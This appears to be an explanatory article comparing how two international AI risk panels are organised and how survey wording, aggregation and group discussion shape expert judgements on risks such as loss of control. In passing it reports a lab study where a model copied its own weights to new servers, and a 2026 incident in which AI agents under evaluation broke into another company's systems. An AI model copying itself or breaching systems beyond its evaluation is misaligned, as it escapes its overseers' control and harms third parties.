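# Expert-panel assessments of AI risk: how panel size, expert selection and working procedure shape their conclusions

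## What is an expert-panel assessment, and how does it differ from a survey or a forecast?

An expert-panel assessment is a report in which a group of appointed experts reviews existing research and states what that research supports. Governments use these reports when a subject is too technical for officials to judge alone, and when the research is too scattered or contested to give a clear answer. They have relied on them for decades in climate policy and nuclear safety, and have begun to use them in AI policy.

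Governments commissioned the *International AI Safety Report* series after the 2023 AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park to review research on general-purpose AI, meaning systems that can perform many kinds of task. The computer scientist Yoshua Bengio chairs the series. Over 100 experts contributed to the second edition (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), and nominees of more than 30 countries and international organisations advised on it.

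The UN General Assembly created the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI in August 2025. According to the United Nations' *FAQ*, its 40 members must produce a yearly assessment of AI's opportunities, risks and impacts outside the military domain, without prescribing policy. Bengio and the journalist Maria Ressa co-chair the panel. Its first text, the United Nations' *Preliminary Report of the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI*, came out in July 2026.

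Expert-panel reports, surveys of AI researchers, expert elicitations and forecasting tournaments use different procedures, but journalists and officials often cite them side by side as if they all measured the same thing, "what experts think".

| Exercise | What goes in | How many judgements become one result | What comes out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expert survey | Separate answers to fixed questions, from whoever replies | The analyst tabulates the answers | A distribution, with a median, a mean and a spread |
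| Expert elicitation | Estimates with ranges and written reasons, from a chosen group with shared background material | Rounds of feedback and revision, then a median or a weighted mean | A probability or quantity with a range around it |
| Forecasting tournament | Probabilities for events with a deadline and a fixed test of what counts | A median or mean of the forecasts | A probability and, after the deadline, a score |
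| Expert-panel assessment | Published research, including results from the other three | Drafting, review and agreement on a text | Sentences, often without a number |

An aggregation rule combines several experts' judgements into one, and the choice of rule can change the result substantially. Suppose three experts put the chance of some event at 1%, 5% and 20%. Their median is 5% and their mean is 8.7%. If the organisers give half the weight to the first expert, because she did best on a set of test questions, and split the rest evenly, the weighted average is 6.75%. A drafting committee with the same three members might instead agree to write that the event is unlikely but cannot be ruled out.

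### One question, asked four ways

Whether AI systems will escape human control within ten years depends on what counts as losing control. Bengio and colleagues define loss of control as a situation in which one or more general-purpose AI systems operate outside anyone's control, and regaining control is extremely costly or impossible. This definition is workable, but someone would still have to decide what counts as "extremely costly".

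In a survey, the organisers send the question to a long list of researchers and count the replies. The closest real example is a 2023 survey reported in *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024). In it, 661 respondents estimated the probability, with no time limit, that human inability to control future advanced AI would cause human extinction or a similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the species. The median answer was 10%. The mean was 19.4%, with a standard deviation of 26 points, because a minority gave very high answers. The respondents did not confer, and only 15% of the people contacted took part in the survey at all. The useful result is the spread of answers, most of which is lost when the survey is quoted as a single number.

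An expert elicitation usually involves fewer people than a survey and asks much more of each. *Scalable Delphi* (2026) traces the approach back to the Delphi method of the 1960s, with its repeated rounds, anonymous feedback and controlled contact between experts, and to later protocols that give more weight to experts who perform better. One version now used for AI risk is the IDEA protocol (investigate, discuss, estimate, aggregate), which *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (2025) sets out step by step. Each expert studies the background material alone and makes a first estimate, with a written reason. The organisers collate these estimates, using the median so that outliers count for less, and steer a discussion towards the points of disagreement. Each expert then makes a second estimate, which need not match the others' or differ from the first. *Mapping AI Benchmark Data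 to Quantitative Risk Estimates Through Expert Elicitation* (2025) explains that the discussion is meant to clear up ambiguous wording and share evidence.

This procedure is slow. In *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (2025), an estimate consists of a best guess, a lowest and a highest plausible value, and the expert's confidence that the truth lies between them. One model of ransomware attacks needed 50 such estimates from every expert, and the process took weeks or months. Organisers would probably split the ten-year question into parts before using this procedure. For example, experts could give a range for each of the three conditions that Bengio and colleagues name for loss of control: AI systems have the necessary capabilities, they have a propensity to use them harmfully, and people deploy them where they can do damage.

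*Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026) reports a much larger elicitation, a three-round Delphi study with 272 experts in late 2025. It treats AI systems that pursue unintended goals, which is close to the ten-year question, separately from "AI possessing dangerous capabilities", one of the risks the experts rated most severe. The two overlap, because dangerous capabilities can do harm through misaligned systems (systems whose behaviour conflicts with what people intend) as well as through deliberate misuse. On average, the experts gave dangerous capabilities a 21.5% chance of causing catastrophic harm by late 2030 if nobody adds new safeguards (95% confidence interval 16.9% to 26.4%). The interval describes how precisely the study estimated the panel's average opinion, and it would shrink with more participants whether or not they were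 right.

A forecasting tournament also scores its participants. They submit probabilities, and after the deadline the organisers compare each forecast with the outcome. A common measure is the Brier score, the squared difference between the stated probability and what happened (1 for yes, 0 for no). Lower scores are better. A forecaster who gives a 10% chance that AI systems will escape control before 2036 scores 0.01 if they do not and 0.81 if they do. One who says 40% scores 0.16 or 0.36. The organisers have to settle in advance who decides whether a system has escaped, which is difficult. Saeri and colleagues cite the best-known tournament on such questions, the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, for an estimate of roughly 3% that AI causes human extinction this century. If extinction occurred, nobody would be left to score the forecasts.

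The 10%, 21.5% and 3% estimates are mostly answers to different questions, so they conflict less than they appear to. In the Delphi study, a catastrophe could mean a million deaths or $100 billion in losses, which is far short of extinction. The time limits on the three estimates also differ, ranging from five years to none.

An expert-panel assessment states its conclusions in prose. Bengio and colleagues, for example, write, "Expert opinion on the likelihood of loss of control varies greatly," and trace the disagreement to different expectations about what future systems will be able to do, how they will tend to behave and where people will deploy them. A survey median cannot supply that explanation. But unlike a forecast, the statement gives no probability, and nobody will be able to score it later because it will be true whether or not loss of control occurs. Panel conclusions are also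 negotiated, in a loose sense. For the *International AI Safety Report*, the writers decide on the text after several groups of reviewers have commented, while the United Nations panel claims "broad consensus" and does not expect any member to endorse every point.

These methods also overlap. The 2026 edition of the *International AI Safety Report* contains forecasts that its writers developed with the Forecasting Research Institute, and the UN panel relies on a large elicitation for its figures on economic growth. An assessment can therefore inherit any flaws in the surveys or elicitations it uses.

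### Random error, shared error and calibration

Averaging many opinions removes some mistakes but not others. One expert may misread the question, another may have just watched an impressive demonstration, and a third may have spent the week with a model that could not count. Random errors like these push estimates in different directions, so they tend to cancel out in a large group. The average can therefore be fairly accurate even when most of the individual guesses are poor.

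A shared error is a mistake that many panel members have in common. If they all trust the same flawed test result, adding a thousand more people who trust it will make the panel's estimate very precise but still wrong.

The 2023 survey seems to show this. A separate group of 1,321 respondents answered a broader question, about the chance that future AI advances of any kind would lead to extinction or permanent disempowerment. Loss of control is only one way for that to happen, so the broader event must be at least as likely as the narrower one. Yet respondents gave lower answers to the broader question, with a median of 5% against 10% and a mean of 16.2% against 19.4%. A smaller survey in 2022 showed the same pattern. Chance is an unlikely explanation with groups this large. More likely, mentioning loss of control raised estimates across the group, or leaving it out let respondents overlook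 it. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* describes the answers as mostly consistent, which is fair for their rough magnitude. Still, at least one of the two averages is wrong, and adding respondents would not have corrected it.

Forecasters are well calibrated if events happen about as often as their stated probabilities imply. If they give 10% to each of a hundred events, about ten should happen. Checking this takes many resolved questions, so no one can show that they are calibrated about loss of control, which has no record of past cases. They can offer only a good record on other questions and an argument that the skill carries over. Saeri and colleagues describe their own figures as a summary of what experts believe, not as calibrated frequencies.

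### Why AI risk needs judgement at all

Insurers can estimate the probability of a house fire by counting past fires, but the gravest AI risks have very few precedents to count. Using evidence published before December 2025, Bengio and colleagues judged that AI systems lacked the capabilities needed for loss of control. They based their analysis of such future risks on modelling exercises, laboratory studies and theory. In one of those laboratory studies, a model was given the opportunity to copy code and weights (the learned numbers that determine how a model behaves) to new servers, and it did so. The researchers had presented the code and weights to the model as its own. People have to judge how far that result applies to a commercial system in 2030, because the experiment can't establish this.

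AI also changes while the experts are writing. The United Nations panel cites a finding that the length of certain software tasks that leading systems can complete has been doubling every four to seven months. At that pace, leading systems can complete tasks about three to eight times as long as those that systems could complete a year earlier, so evidence can become outdated quickly.

AI companies largely design the safety tests for their own products, and the United Nations panel notes that government experts mainly see the test data that developers choose to share. The members of any panel, however large, will therefore tend to read the same selected results and can easily make the same errors.

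Together these conditions produce what both reports call the evidence dilemma. If policymakers act before the evidence is clear, they may entrench ineffective or harmful measures, but if they wait, the damage may already be done. Bengio and colleagues give both risks equal weight, whereas the UN panel's executive summary emphasizes the danger of acting too late. The UN panel concedes that governments always decide under uncertainty, but argues that AI is a distinct case because capabilities are advancing faster than regulation, a few companies build the systems, systems that act on their own are qualitatively different from earlier ones, and some mistakes leave no chance to try again.

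The dilemma also explains why a panel's make-up matters. The *International AI Safety Report* deliberately concentrates on the risks that scientists understand least. Evidence constrains the conclusions least on those risks, so that is where a different panel could most easily have reached different ones.

### Three routes from a panel's design to its conclusions

A panel's design can change which topics it covers. Bengio and colleagues narrowed the 2026 edition to "emerging risks" at the frontier of AI capabilities and dropped the 2025 edition's coverage of bias, environmental impacts, privacy and copyright. The UN panel, which had a wider mandate, covered bias, privacy, environmental damage, agriculture and child safety. The two reports therefore give a minister different lists of problems, even if their authors agree on every fact.

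Design can also change how likely or how severe a risk appears. A panel that reports the median of the 661 answers from the 2023 survey will tell governments that AI researchers see a one-in-ten chance of disaster through loss of control, while a panel that reports the mean will say nearly one in five. On severity, the *International Scientific Report on the Safety of Advanced AI (Interim Report)* (2024), the forerunner of the present series, cautioned that an irreversible loss of control over some systems would not necessarily be catastrophic. The 2026 edition's opening summary on the same risk notes that some experts take seriously outcomes as bad as human extinction.

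A panel's design can also change how firmly it words a finding, even when its members' estimates stay the same. A 2024 assessment called the likelihood of extreme control failures "highly contentious", and one in February 2026 said opinion on it "varies greatly". In July 2026 the United Nations panel wrote that, as AI systems gain more agency, "the risk of losing control of one or more AI agents grows significantly". One person could agree with all three statements without contradiction, but the first two describe disagreement among experts, while the UN statement describes the risk itself, and an official would reasonably read it as a warning. Some of the change in tone may come from the two years of new test results between the first statement and the last, rather than from who sat on the panels or how they worked.

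## How are the two international AI risk reports written?

Yoshua Bengio has a leading role in both projects, but with very different powers. As Chair of the *International AI Safety Report*, he chooses the writers and makes the final decisions on the text. On the UN panel, he is one of two co-chairs, and the report appears in the name of all 40 members, whom the General Assembly appointed. The projects also differ in who pays for the work, how long it takes and what governments can do to a draft.

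### A British commission with an international advisory panel

The United Kingdom, as host of the Bletchley summit in November 2023, commissioned Bengio to produce the report that the governments there had asked for. It placed the secretariat in its AI Safety Institute, a government body now called the AI Security Institute. According to the UK government (2025), the UK agreed with the participating countries to keep providing the secretariat until they settled on a long-term international home for it. The institute still housed the secretariat when the second edition came out in February 2026. Nine of the staff named in that edition worked at the institute and five at Mila, the Montréal research institute that Bengio founded. The British Crown owns the copyright.

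The UK government's *International Scientific Report on Advanced AI Safety* (2024), a short document of principles and procedures, sets out the working rules. When the UK government announced the rules, it named the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC) as one inspiration. But they leave out the IPCC's line-by-line approval, in which governments must accept each sentence of a summary before publication.

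Under these rules, the Chair decides the report's scope, writers, content and wording. He also appoints a group of senior advisers. The secretariat manages the recruitment of writers and advises him on whom to choose. It also collects the Expert Advisory Panel's comments, coordinates the resulting edits, and advises him on making the text suitable for policymakers. British officials therefore have several chances to influence the report, but the rules don't give them the power to overrule the Chair.

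Governments and international bodies nominate the members of the Expert Advisory Panel. The panel must meet at least twice for each report, with the Chair presiding, to give feedback on drafts. If members disagree, the Chair and the secretariat first try to bring them to a consensus, and if that fails the Chair decides. Members can't block the text, but those who still object after receiving a near-final version can have their view noted in a footnote or an appendix. The rules don't give this option to the writers or the senior advisers, who share credit for the report.

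Under the same document, contributors should state where experts agree, explain where and why they disagree, and make no policy recommendations. Because the field moves quickly, writers may cite research that has not been peer reviewed if the source is of high quality. The rules do not define high quality, so the writers must judge it, and the Chair makes the final decision.

These procedures applied only to the two versions of the first report, the interim one of May 2024 and the full one of January 2025. The document called for a review of the rules before any later edition. By July 2025, the web page that hosts them, the UK government's *International AI Safety Report* (2024), had recorded only one change, a new list of Expert Advisory Panel members. In the 2026 edition, Bengio and colleagues still give the Chair "ultimate responsibility", the same words as in the 2024 rules. They also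 write that the writing team "jointly had full discretion" over the content. That phrase probably refers to independence from governments, since the 2024 rules do not give the writers a vote.

### Who writes, and who only comments

The front matter of the 2026 edition lists its contributors by role. The last column below combines the process that edition describes with the powers set out in the 2024 rules.

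| Role | People | Part in the report |
|---|---|---|
| Chair | 1 | Appoints the writers and Senior Advisers, decides scope and final wording |
| Lead writers | 2 | Lead the writing team with the Chair |
| Chapter leads | 3 | Lead the work on chapters |
| Core writers | 4 | Draft text and consider reviewers' comments |
| Writing group | 24 | Draft text and consider reviewers' comments |
| Advisers to the Chair | 2 | Helped to plan the report from February to July 2025, then became consultants |
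| Senior Advisers | 24 | Review the consolidated draft |
| Expert Advisory Panel | 32 | Give technical feedback on the consolidated draft |
| Secretariat | 14 | Handles administration, collects comments and coordinates edits |

These roles add up to 92 people, excluding the secretariat and assuming one nominee for each country or organisation on the advisory panel. Bengio and colleagues put the number of experts at over 100, so their figure probably includes some outside reviewers or secretariat staff. PR Newswire's press release *2026 International AI Safety Report Charts Rapid Changes and Emerging Risks* describes the report as "authored by" over 100 independent experts. According to the report itself, however, a team of just over 30 wrote it, and presumably far fewer worked on any one passage.

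Sources also disagree on the total for the previous edition. The abstract of the January 2025 report gives 100 contributors, while *First international AI safety report says our choices and judgment are key*, an article in the trade publication GRIP, gives 96. The apparent growth between editions is therefore too small to mean much. The totals also combine writers and commenters, so they are a poor guide to how many people shaped a finding.

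Planning for the 2026 edition began in February 2025, a year before publication. The project also issued two interim updates during that year, according to the blog dearhueman (2026). For the main report, outside specialists read early drafts of the material in their own fields. The team then combined the material into one draft and sent it to the Expert Advisory Panel, the Senior Advisers, and representatives of companies and civil society. The writers, chapter leads, lead writers and Chair considered the comments and adopted them "where appropriate".

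The report's acknowledgements list about 70 informal reviewers, some 30 civil-society organisations and 18 companies, including Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. These five companies build the kind of system that the report assesses, and they saw the text before publication. They can correct factual mistakes that nobody else could notice, but they also have an interest in how the report describes their products. Five of the civil-society organisations, including SaferAI and the Centre for the Governance of AI, also had staff on the writing team.

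### Which governments took part in the 2026 edition?

For the January 2025 edition, 30 countries, the European Union, the UN and the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD) each nominated someone to the Expert Advisory Panel. The UK government's membership notice of July 2025, *International AI Safety Report*, still listed 30 countries and named a deputy general counsel from the Department of Commerce as the American nominee. The February 2026 edition lists 29 countries. Comparing the two lists shows that only the United States left and no country joined.

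*Disappointed But Not Surprised*, a post in the personal newsletter equitablefutures, reports that Bengio confirmed the United States had declined to back the 2026 edition. No government signs or approves the report. In practice, a government takes part by nominating someone to comment on the draft. The American government gave up this formal way of contributing, but members of the writing group worked at Stanford, Princeton, MIT and other American universities, and the largest American AI companies were among the reviewers.

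The July 2025 notice also shows that the word "expert" applies only loosely to the advisory panel. It named 31 people and left the Australian and Philippine seats open. More than half of the 31 worked for a national government, a public agency or the EU's AI Office. Others were academics, and Japan's nominee was a senior executive at Sony. According to the notice, members also promote the report's findings in their own countries. A government is more likely to use a report that its own nominee has read and commented on, which may be the main reason for having such a panel. Relying on government nominees also means that many of the reviewers answer to ministers.

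### How governments set up the UN panel

Governments created the UN panel through negotiation. A temporary UN advisory body proposed a scientific panel on AI in 2024, and in September of that year governments took up the idea in the Global Digital Compact, an agreement on digital cooperation. They settled the details in resolution 79/325, *Terms of reference and modalities for the establishment and functioning* (2025), which the UN General Assembly adopted by consensus on 26 August 2025.

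Under the resolution, the members serve for three years in a personal capacity. They write a yearly report and can also issue thematic briefs when they think them necessary. They elect two co-chairs, one from a developing country and one from a developed country, and may choose up to three vice-chairs. They may also form working groups and consult outside experts informally. The co-chairs update the General Assembly and hear governments' views up to twice a year, and the panel presents its report each year at the Global Dialogue on AI Governance, a UN meeting of governments and other interested parties. None of these steps gives governments a right to approve the text.

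Governments did limit the subject, however. In the UN General Assembly's June 2025 draft, the exclusion of military AI applied only to the resolution itself, which "does not touch the development or use" of AI for military purposes. The final version explicitly extends the exclusion to the panel's activities. The UN panel's July 2026 report therefore leaves out autonomous weapons. It also treats the malicious use of chemical and biological technologies as outside the panel's mandate where the military domain is concerned, but still discusses such misuse by non-state actors. The absence of military AI from the panel's reports does not mean the panel found the risk to be small.

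The General Assembly may decide whether to continue the panel when it reviews the Global Digital Compact in 2027, about halfway through the first members' three-year term.

### From 2,600 applicants to a recorded vote

The General Assembly asked the Secretary-General to hold an open call and recommend 40 people based on expertise, an interdisciplinary perspective, and regional and gender balance. He also had to give "due consideration" to governments' nominations. No more than two members could share a nationality or an affiliation, and UN employees could not serve. Candidates had to disclose financial, professional and personal interests that might affect their impartiality, and members must continue to do so after appointment.

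The call ran from 25 September to 31 October 2025 and drew more than 2,600 applications from over 140 countries, according to the United Nations FAQ, so roughly one applicant in 65 got a place. The International Telecommunication Union (ITU), UNESCO and the UN Office for Digital and Emerging Technologies reviewed the candidates, according to Secretary-General António Guterres's *Statement by the Secretary-General upon the appointment of the members*. Guterres proposed 40 candidates on 4 February 2026, according to IISD's *UN Secretary-General Proposes Experts to Serve on Scientific Panel on AI*. They were 19 women and 21 men from 37 countries, with two each from China, Germany and the United States.

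Appointments of this kind often go through without a vote, but the United States asked for one. The Assembly approved the whole list by 117 votes to 2, with 2 abstentions, according to the United Nations' *General Assembly Appoints Artificial Intelligence Panel, Names Joint Inspection Unit Members*. The United States and Paraguay voted against, and Tunisia and Ukraine abstained. The other 72 of the UN's 193 member states recorded no vote, so about three-fifths of the membership voted for the list.

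The American representative objected to the panel's existence, calling it and the Global Dialogue "a significant overreach of the UN's mandate and competence". She told the UN to concentrate on peace, human rights and humanitarian aid instead of trying to "regulate or stifle" a technology that will shape economic and strategic competition. The complaint about regulation fits the panel poorly, because the resolution gives it no regulatory power and requires its reports to be non-prescriptive. The objection is stronger as a political prediction, since governments may well use the panel's findings to argue for rules that Washington opposes.

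Ukraine supported the panel but had "serious reservations" about one member, who was nominated by Russia. Its representative alleged that this person had close links with Russian institutions, including a managerial role at a large state-owned bank, and saw a potential conflict of interest. The resolution requires candidates to declare such ties but does not specify which ones disqualify them, so disclosure alone would not resolve this concern. Because the Assembly voted on the list as a whole, Ukraine could register its objection only by abstaining on all 40 names.

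Even governments that voted for the panel wanted different things from it. China asked the members to treat helping countries develop their own AI skills and institutions (capacity-building) as a core issue. The United Kingdom urged them to agree on and publish procedures for writing reports, using evidence and handling differences of opinion. The UK had done roughly the same for the *International AI Safety Report* two years earlier. The UN resolution contains no equivalent of that report's rule for handling disputes.

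### Three months to write a report

At their first meeting, held online on 3 March 2026, the members elected Bengio and Ressa as co-chairs. Guterres told them they had a few months to establish their working methods, set priorities, form working groups and deliver an assessment (*Amid Rising Global Tensions, Secretary-General Urges Trusted Scientific Guidance on Artificial Intelligence*). The deadline was fixed because the Global Dialogue was due to open in Geneva on 6 July.

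The UN panel's members held a three-day plenary in person and more than 60 virtual meetings in about three months, though presumably not every member attended every meeting. The report came out on 1 July. The UN's FAQ had announced an "inaugural annual report" for that month, but the members called the July report preliminary and described it as a foundation for wider consultation with external experts. The next annual report is due for the second Global Dialogue, in New York in May 2027, according to the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI's *Preliminary Report* page.

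The UN panel published its first report before most of the consultation it thought it needed had taken place, and its members had little time to argue about the conclusions. The *International AI Safety Report* was prepared over a period about three times as long, covered a narrower subject, and could build on a previous edition.

The panel reports the number of meetings and a standard of "broad consensus", but describes no procedure for resolving disputes. Its members formally serve as UN experts on mission, and in that capacity each has promised not to take instructions from any government or other source. The UN does not review or approve the findings.

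UN staff are nonetheless closely involved in the work. Amandeep Singh Gill, the UN's Under-Secretary-General for Digital and Emerging Technologies, coordinates a secretariat of about 20 named people. Three of them, from the United Nations University, helped to draft and edit the report. To protect the panel's independence, they answer to its members on content and to the university only on administrative matters. Nine more served as rapporteurs, most of them from UNESCO, the ITU and the UN human rights office. The footnote that sets out this reporting line does not cover them. UNESCO and the ITU also helped to screen the candidates for the panel, so they had a role in both choosing the members and supplying some of the people who helped them write. The panel is more independent of the UN in its final authority than in its day-to-day work, though that does not mean that anyone steered the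 text.

The General Assembly created no dedicated budget for this work. It asked the Secretary-General to provide support within existing resources and invited governments, companies, foundations and other donors to contribute voluntarily, on condition that their contributions be made public. The panel's first report acknowledges money and in-kind help from the governments of Germany, Japan and Spain and from the Omidyar Network Fund, a private philanthropy. It doesn't give amounts, and it lists no AI company among the donors.

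### A faster route for urgent subjects

In July the panel named likely subjects for its thematic briefs, such as the environment, child safety and governance instruments. But its first brief, released on 21 September 2026, was an assessment of an incident that summer in which AI agents under evaluation at OpenAI broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. The members issued it as an "advance unedited version" while world leaders were in New York for the General Assembly, according to the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI's press release, *Key Risk Factors for AI Loss of Control Came Together in 2026* (2026).

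The choice of subject shows how much freedom the resolution gives the members, who needed no government's permission to examine a named company's failure within the same season. However, releasing an unedited brief this quickly gives outsiders less opportunity to catch mistakes before officials begin to quote it.

The UN panel's brief also defines loss of control more broadly than the 2026 *International AI Safety Report*, although Bengio helped to lead the groups behind both. The panel counts any situation in which people cannot reliably direct, constrain or stop an autonomous AI system. The report's definition adds the condition that regaining control be extremely costly or impossible, so an incident that people eventually contain could meet only the UN definition. The panel does not predict a severe loss of control, but it does not treat the uncertainty as evidence that systems will stay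 controllable.

### The two procedures side by side

| | *International AI Safety Report*, 2026 edition | UN AI panel, July 2026 report |
|---|---|---|
| Appointing body | The UK commissioned the Chair, who appoints the writers and Senior Advisers | The General Assembly, from the Secretary-General's list |
| Size | A Chair and 33 writers, with 24 Senior Advisers and 32 nominees on the advisory panel | 40 members, with three drafting staff and nine rapporteurs |
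| Time available | About a year, including planning | Just under four months from first meeting to publication |
| External review | Specialists, Senior Advisers, companies and civil society read drafts | Informal consultation is optional, with wider consultation planned after publication |
| Government role | Nominees comment on drafts and, under the 2024 rules, can record a dissent | Governments nominate candidates, vote on the list and hear updates |
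| Final authority | The Chair | The panel, by broad consensus |

Neither report needs government approval. Governments comment on the draft of the *International AI Safety Report* but have almost no formal control over who writes it. For the UN panel's report, they vote on the authors and then have no formal part in the drafting. A government that disliked a likely conclusion would therefore have to act when the UN panel's authors are being chosen, or when the *International AI Safety Report* is in draft.

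The two groups share other people besides Bengio. Bernhard Schölkopf and Teresa Ludermir, both Senior Advisers on the 2026 edition, are members of the UN panel. So is Balaraman Ravindran, who was India's nominee to the Expert Advisory Panel in July 2025. Gill, who coordinates the UN secretariat, was the UN's nominee to the Expert Advisory Panel at that time. The UN panel also cites the 2026 edition as evidence, for example when it argues that assurance of safety depends largely on the goodwill of AI developers. When the two reports agree, a minister should therefore give their agreement less weight than agreement between two independent reports.

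## What goes wrong when experts are asked for judgements?

Both AI reports depend on experts judging how sure they are and agreeing on a text with colleagues who know different things. Researchers have tested both skills and found them weak enough that organisers of expert elicitations have designed procedures to compensate.

### Ranges that are too narrow

Suppose an expert gives ranges for ten quantities and says she is 90% sure that each range contains the true value. About one of the ten should miss. If three miss, she may just have been unlucky, since a perfectly calibrated expert would have three or more misses about 7% of the time. The chance of four or more is about 1%, and of five or more about 0.2%. Roger Cooke, who has worked on elicitation methods since the 1980s, uses a probability of this kind to score experts from 0 to 1. He calls the score statistical accuracy.

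Colson and Cooke (2018), in *Expert Elicitation*, gathered the scores of 320 experts, all established specialists, from 33 studies that ended by March 2015. Each expert answered between seven and 17 questions from their own field, and the organisers either knew the true values or would learn them during the study. Only 87 experts scored above 0.05, the conventional threshold below which statisticians reject a hypothesis. Here, the hypothesis is that the true values fall within an expert's ranges as often as the expert says they will. More than half of the experts scored below 0.005, and about a third below 0.0001. In about a fifth of the studies, nobody scored above 0.05.

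Narrow ranges are a familiar cause of poor scores, but an expert whose estimates all run too high will also score badly. In both cases the ranges mislead anyone who takes them literally.

Anchoring probably accounts for some of the narrowness. When people estimate an uncertain number, they tend to start from a figure they already have in mind and adjust it too little. If they start from their own best guess, the range around it comes out too narrow. They may also start from a number somebody else just mentioned. An AI expert who has read that the median researcher gives a 10% chance of disaster will find it hard to give an estimate that isn't influenced by that figure.

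### The same question in different words

The best evidence on question wording in this field comes from the Expert Survey on Progress in AI, which the research project AI Impacts has run four times since 2016. The *2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* notes that its questions are nearly identical to those of the earlier editions, so readers can compare the answers over time.

Each edition of the survey asks about the same prospect in two ways. Some respondents estimate when "unaided machines can accomplish every task better and more cheaply than human workers", a definition from *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (2017), which reports the 2016 survey. Others estimate when every occupation will be fully automatable, meaning that someone could build machines to do the work better and more cheaply than human workers. Since occupations consist of tasks, every occupation should be automatable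 by the time machines can do every task.

The table gives the year by which respondents, taken together, saw a 50% chance of each. The later dates come from *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* and from Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), a Hungarian news article on the newest edition.

| Survey | Respondents | Every task | Every occupation | Gap in years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
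| 2016 | 352 | 2061 | 2138 | 77 |
| 2022 | 738 | 2059 | 2164 | 105 |
| 2023 | 2,778 | 2047 | 2116 | 69 |
| 2024 | 1,580 | 2042 | 2098 | 56 |

Between 2016 and 2024, a period that includes the release of ChatGPT, the forecast date for every task moved 19 years closer. In every edition of the survey, the change of wording moved the answer by at least 56 years. A panel that quoted only one of the two dates would be giving governments a figure that reflects the wording of the question more than it reflects AI.

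The survey's organisers do not know why the gap is so large. They write, in a passage quoted in thezvi's *AI Impacts Survey*, that it "would seem to be a framing effect" insofar as both questions describe the same event. Respondents might expect society to keep some jobs for people, although the instructions told them to consider feasibility, not adoption, and to ignore jobs such as jury service where being human is an advantage in itself. Anchoring is another possibility. Before the question about all occupations, the 2023 survey asked when machines could replace truck drivers, surgeons, retail salespeople and AI researchers, then asked respondents to think of a job that would be among the last to be automated. People who have just pictured such a job may well choose a later date. Running the question without this preamble would show how much it affects the answers.

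The survey also varies how it asks about dates. Half of the respondents estimate the probability that something will happen by a given year, and the other half name the year by which it will reach a given probability. AI Impacts' *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?* recommends telling people that experts expect full automation to become feasible between 2048 and 2103, instead of quoting a single median year. That seems right, given how far apart the answers are, though the range is too wide to help with pension planning.

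Answers about extinction depend less on wording. The 2023 survey asked four differently worded questions about outcomes as bad as extinction. One produced a median of 5% and another a median of 10%, and according to AI Impacts, none of the four had a median below 5%. Between a third and a half of participants put the chance at 10% or more.

The newest edition, AI Impacts' *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers*, came out in September 2026, but its respondents answered in December 2024. The organisers sent 19,874 invitations and received 2,052 replies, from which they removed people invited by mistake. On the general question about extinction or similarly permanent disempowerment, Portfolio reports a median of 10%, up from 5% a year earlier. The mean rose much less, from 16.2% to 18.3%. People tend to answer such questions in round numbers, so a median can jump from 5% to 10% when a fairly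 small share of respondents change their minds. The doubled median is therefore a misleading measure of how much researchers' opinions changed.

An open question gives a very different impression. Portfolio cites another study, of more than 4,000 AI researchers, in which only 3% named existential risk as their main concern when they could write in their own answer. In the AI Impacts survey, by contrast, 51% gave at least a 10% chance to the worst outcomes. The studies used different samples, and someone can give the worst outcomes a 10% chance and still be more concerned about something else. But a panel could present researchers as relaxed or alarmed, depending on which figure it cited.

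Wording can also cause errors when the experts' answers are reported. The Forecasting Research Institute repeatedly surveys a group of experts called the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP). It asked them what share of the panel would say, in 2030, that AI progress had most closely matched a "rapid" scenario, and the average answer was 23%. The institute's report at first presented this as the probability of that scenario. The institute restored the original wording after a reader objected, according to an update under the forum post *Introducing LEAP*. The two statements differ because an expert who is certain that progress will be moderate may still expect 23% of her colleagues to call it rapid.

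### What groups leave out of the discussion

Committee members can easily fail to tell one another what they know, and so lose the advantage they should have over a survey. *Pooling of Unshared Information in Group Decision Making* (Stasser and Titus, 1985) showed this by asking university students, in groups of four, to choose the best of three imaginary candidates for student body president. Candidate A had eight points in his favour, B and C had four each, and all three had four points against them.

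In 18 groups, every member read everything, and 15 of these groups (83%) chose A. In another 38, each member read all four of A's bad points but only two of his good ones, and saw a more flattering selection of facts about B or C. Together, the four students in each group still held the complete profiles, and the researchers had warned them that their colleagues might have different information. Yet only seven of these groups (18%) chose A.

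Discussion did not help in the version that tilted everyone towards B. Support for A fell from 25% of the students to 20%, while support for B rose from 61% to 75%. After the meeting, students in the groups with divided information remembered more of the winner's good points, most of which they had all read beforehand. Their memory of his bad points, which they would have had to learn mainly from one another, did not improve significantly.

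This happens partly because a fact that more members know has more chances to come up. If each of four members has a 30% chance of mentioning any given fact they know, a fact that only one knows has a 30% chance of coming up, while a fact that all four know has a 76% chance (1 − 0.7⁴). Members also tend to argue for the option they already prefer, so they leave out facts that count against it.

Stasser and Titus expected disagreement to make the groups more thorough, so they split some of them between candidates B and C, but these groups did no better. All seven groups that chose candidate A despite the divided information happened to start with at least two members who already favoured him.

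These were students choosing between fictional people, and a panel of scientists has more time and better reasons to be careful. But the basic pattern has appeared elsewhere. Winquist and Larson (1998), in *Information pooling*, asked three-person groups to work out which of two professors had received a teaching nomination. The groups discussed shared information more than unshared information, but the quality of their decisions depended only on how much unshared information they discussed. Lightle, Kagel and Arkes, in *Information Exchange in Group Decision Making*, list information overload and selective memory as further causes. *Discovery of Hidden Profiles by Decision-Making Groups* suggests that groups may overlook less information if they believe their problem has a demonstrably correct answer, which panels on AI risk can seldom believe.

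On such a panel, everyone has read the same prominent safety tests, but some facts are known only to certain members. A virologist, for example, knows about laboratory work, and someone who has run tests inside an AI company knows how they go wrong. The UN panel recruited its 40 members from many disciplines to get this kind of knowledge. Unless someone asks each member for it directly, much of it may never reach the draft.

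### Early speakers and senior members

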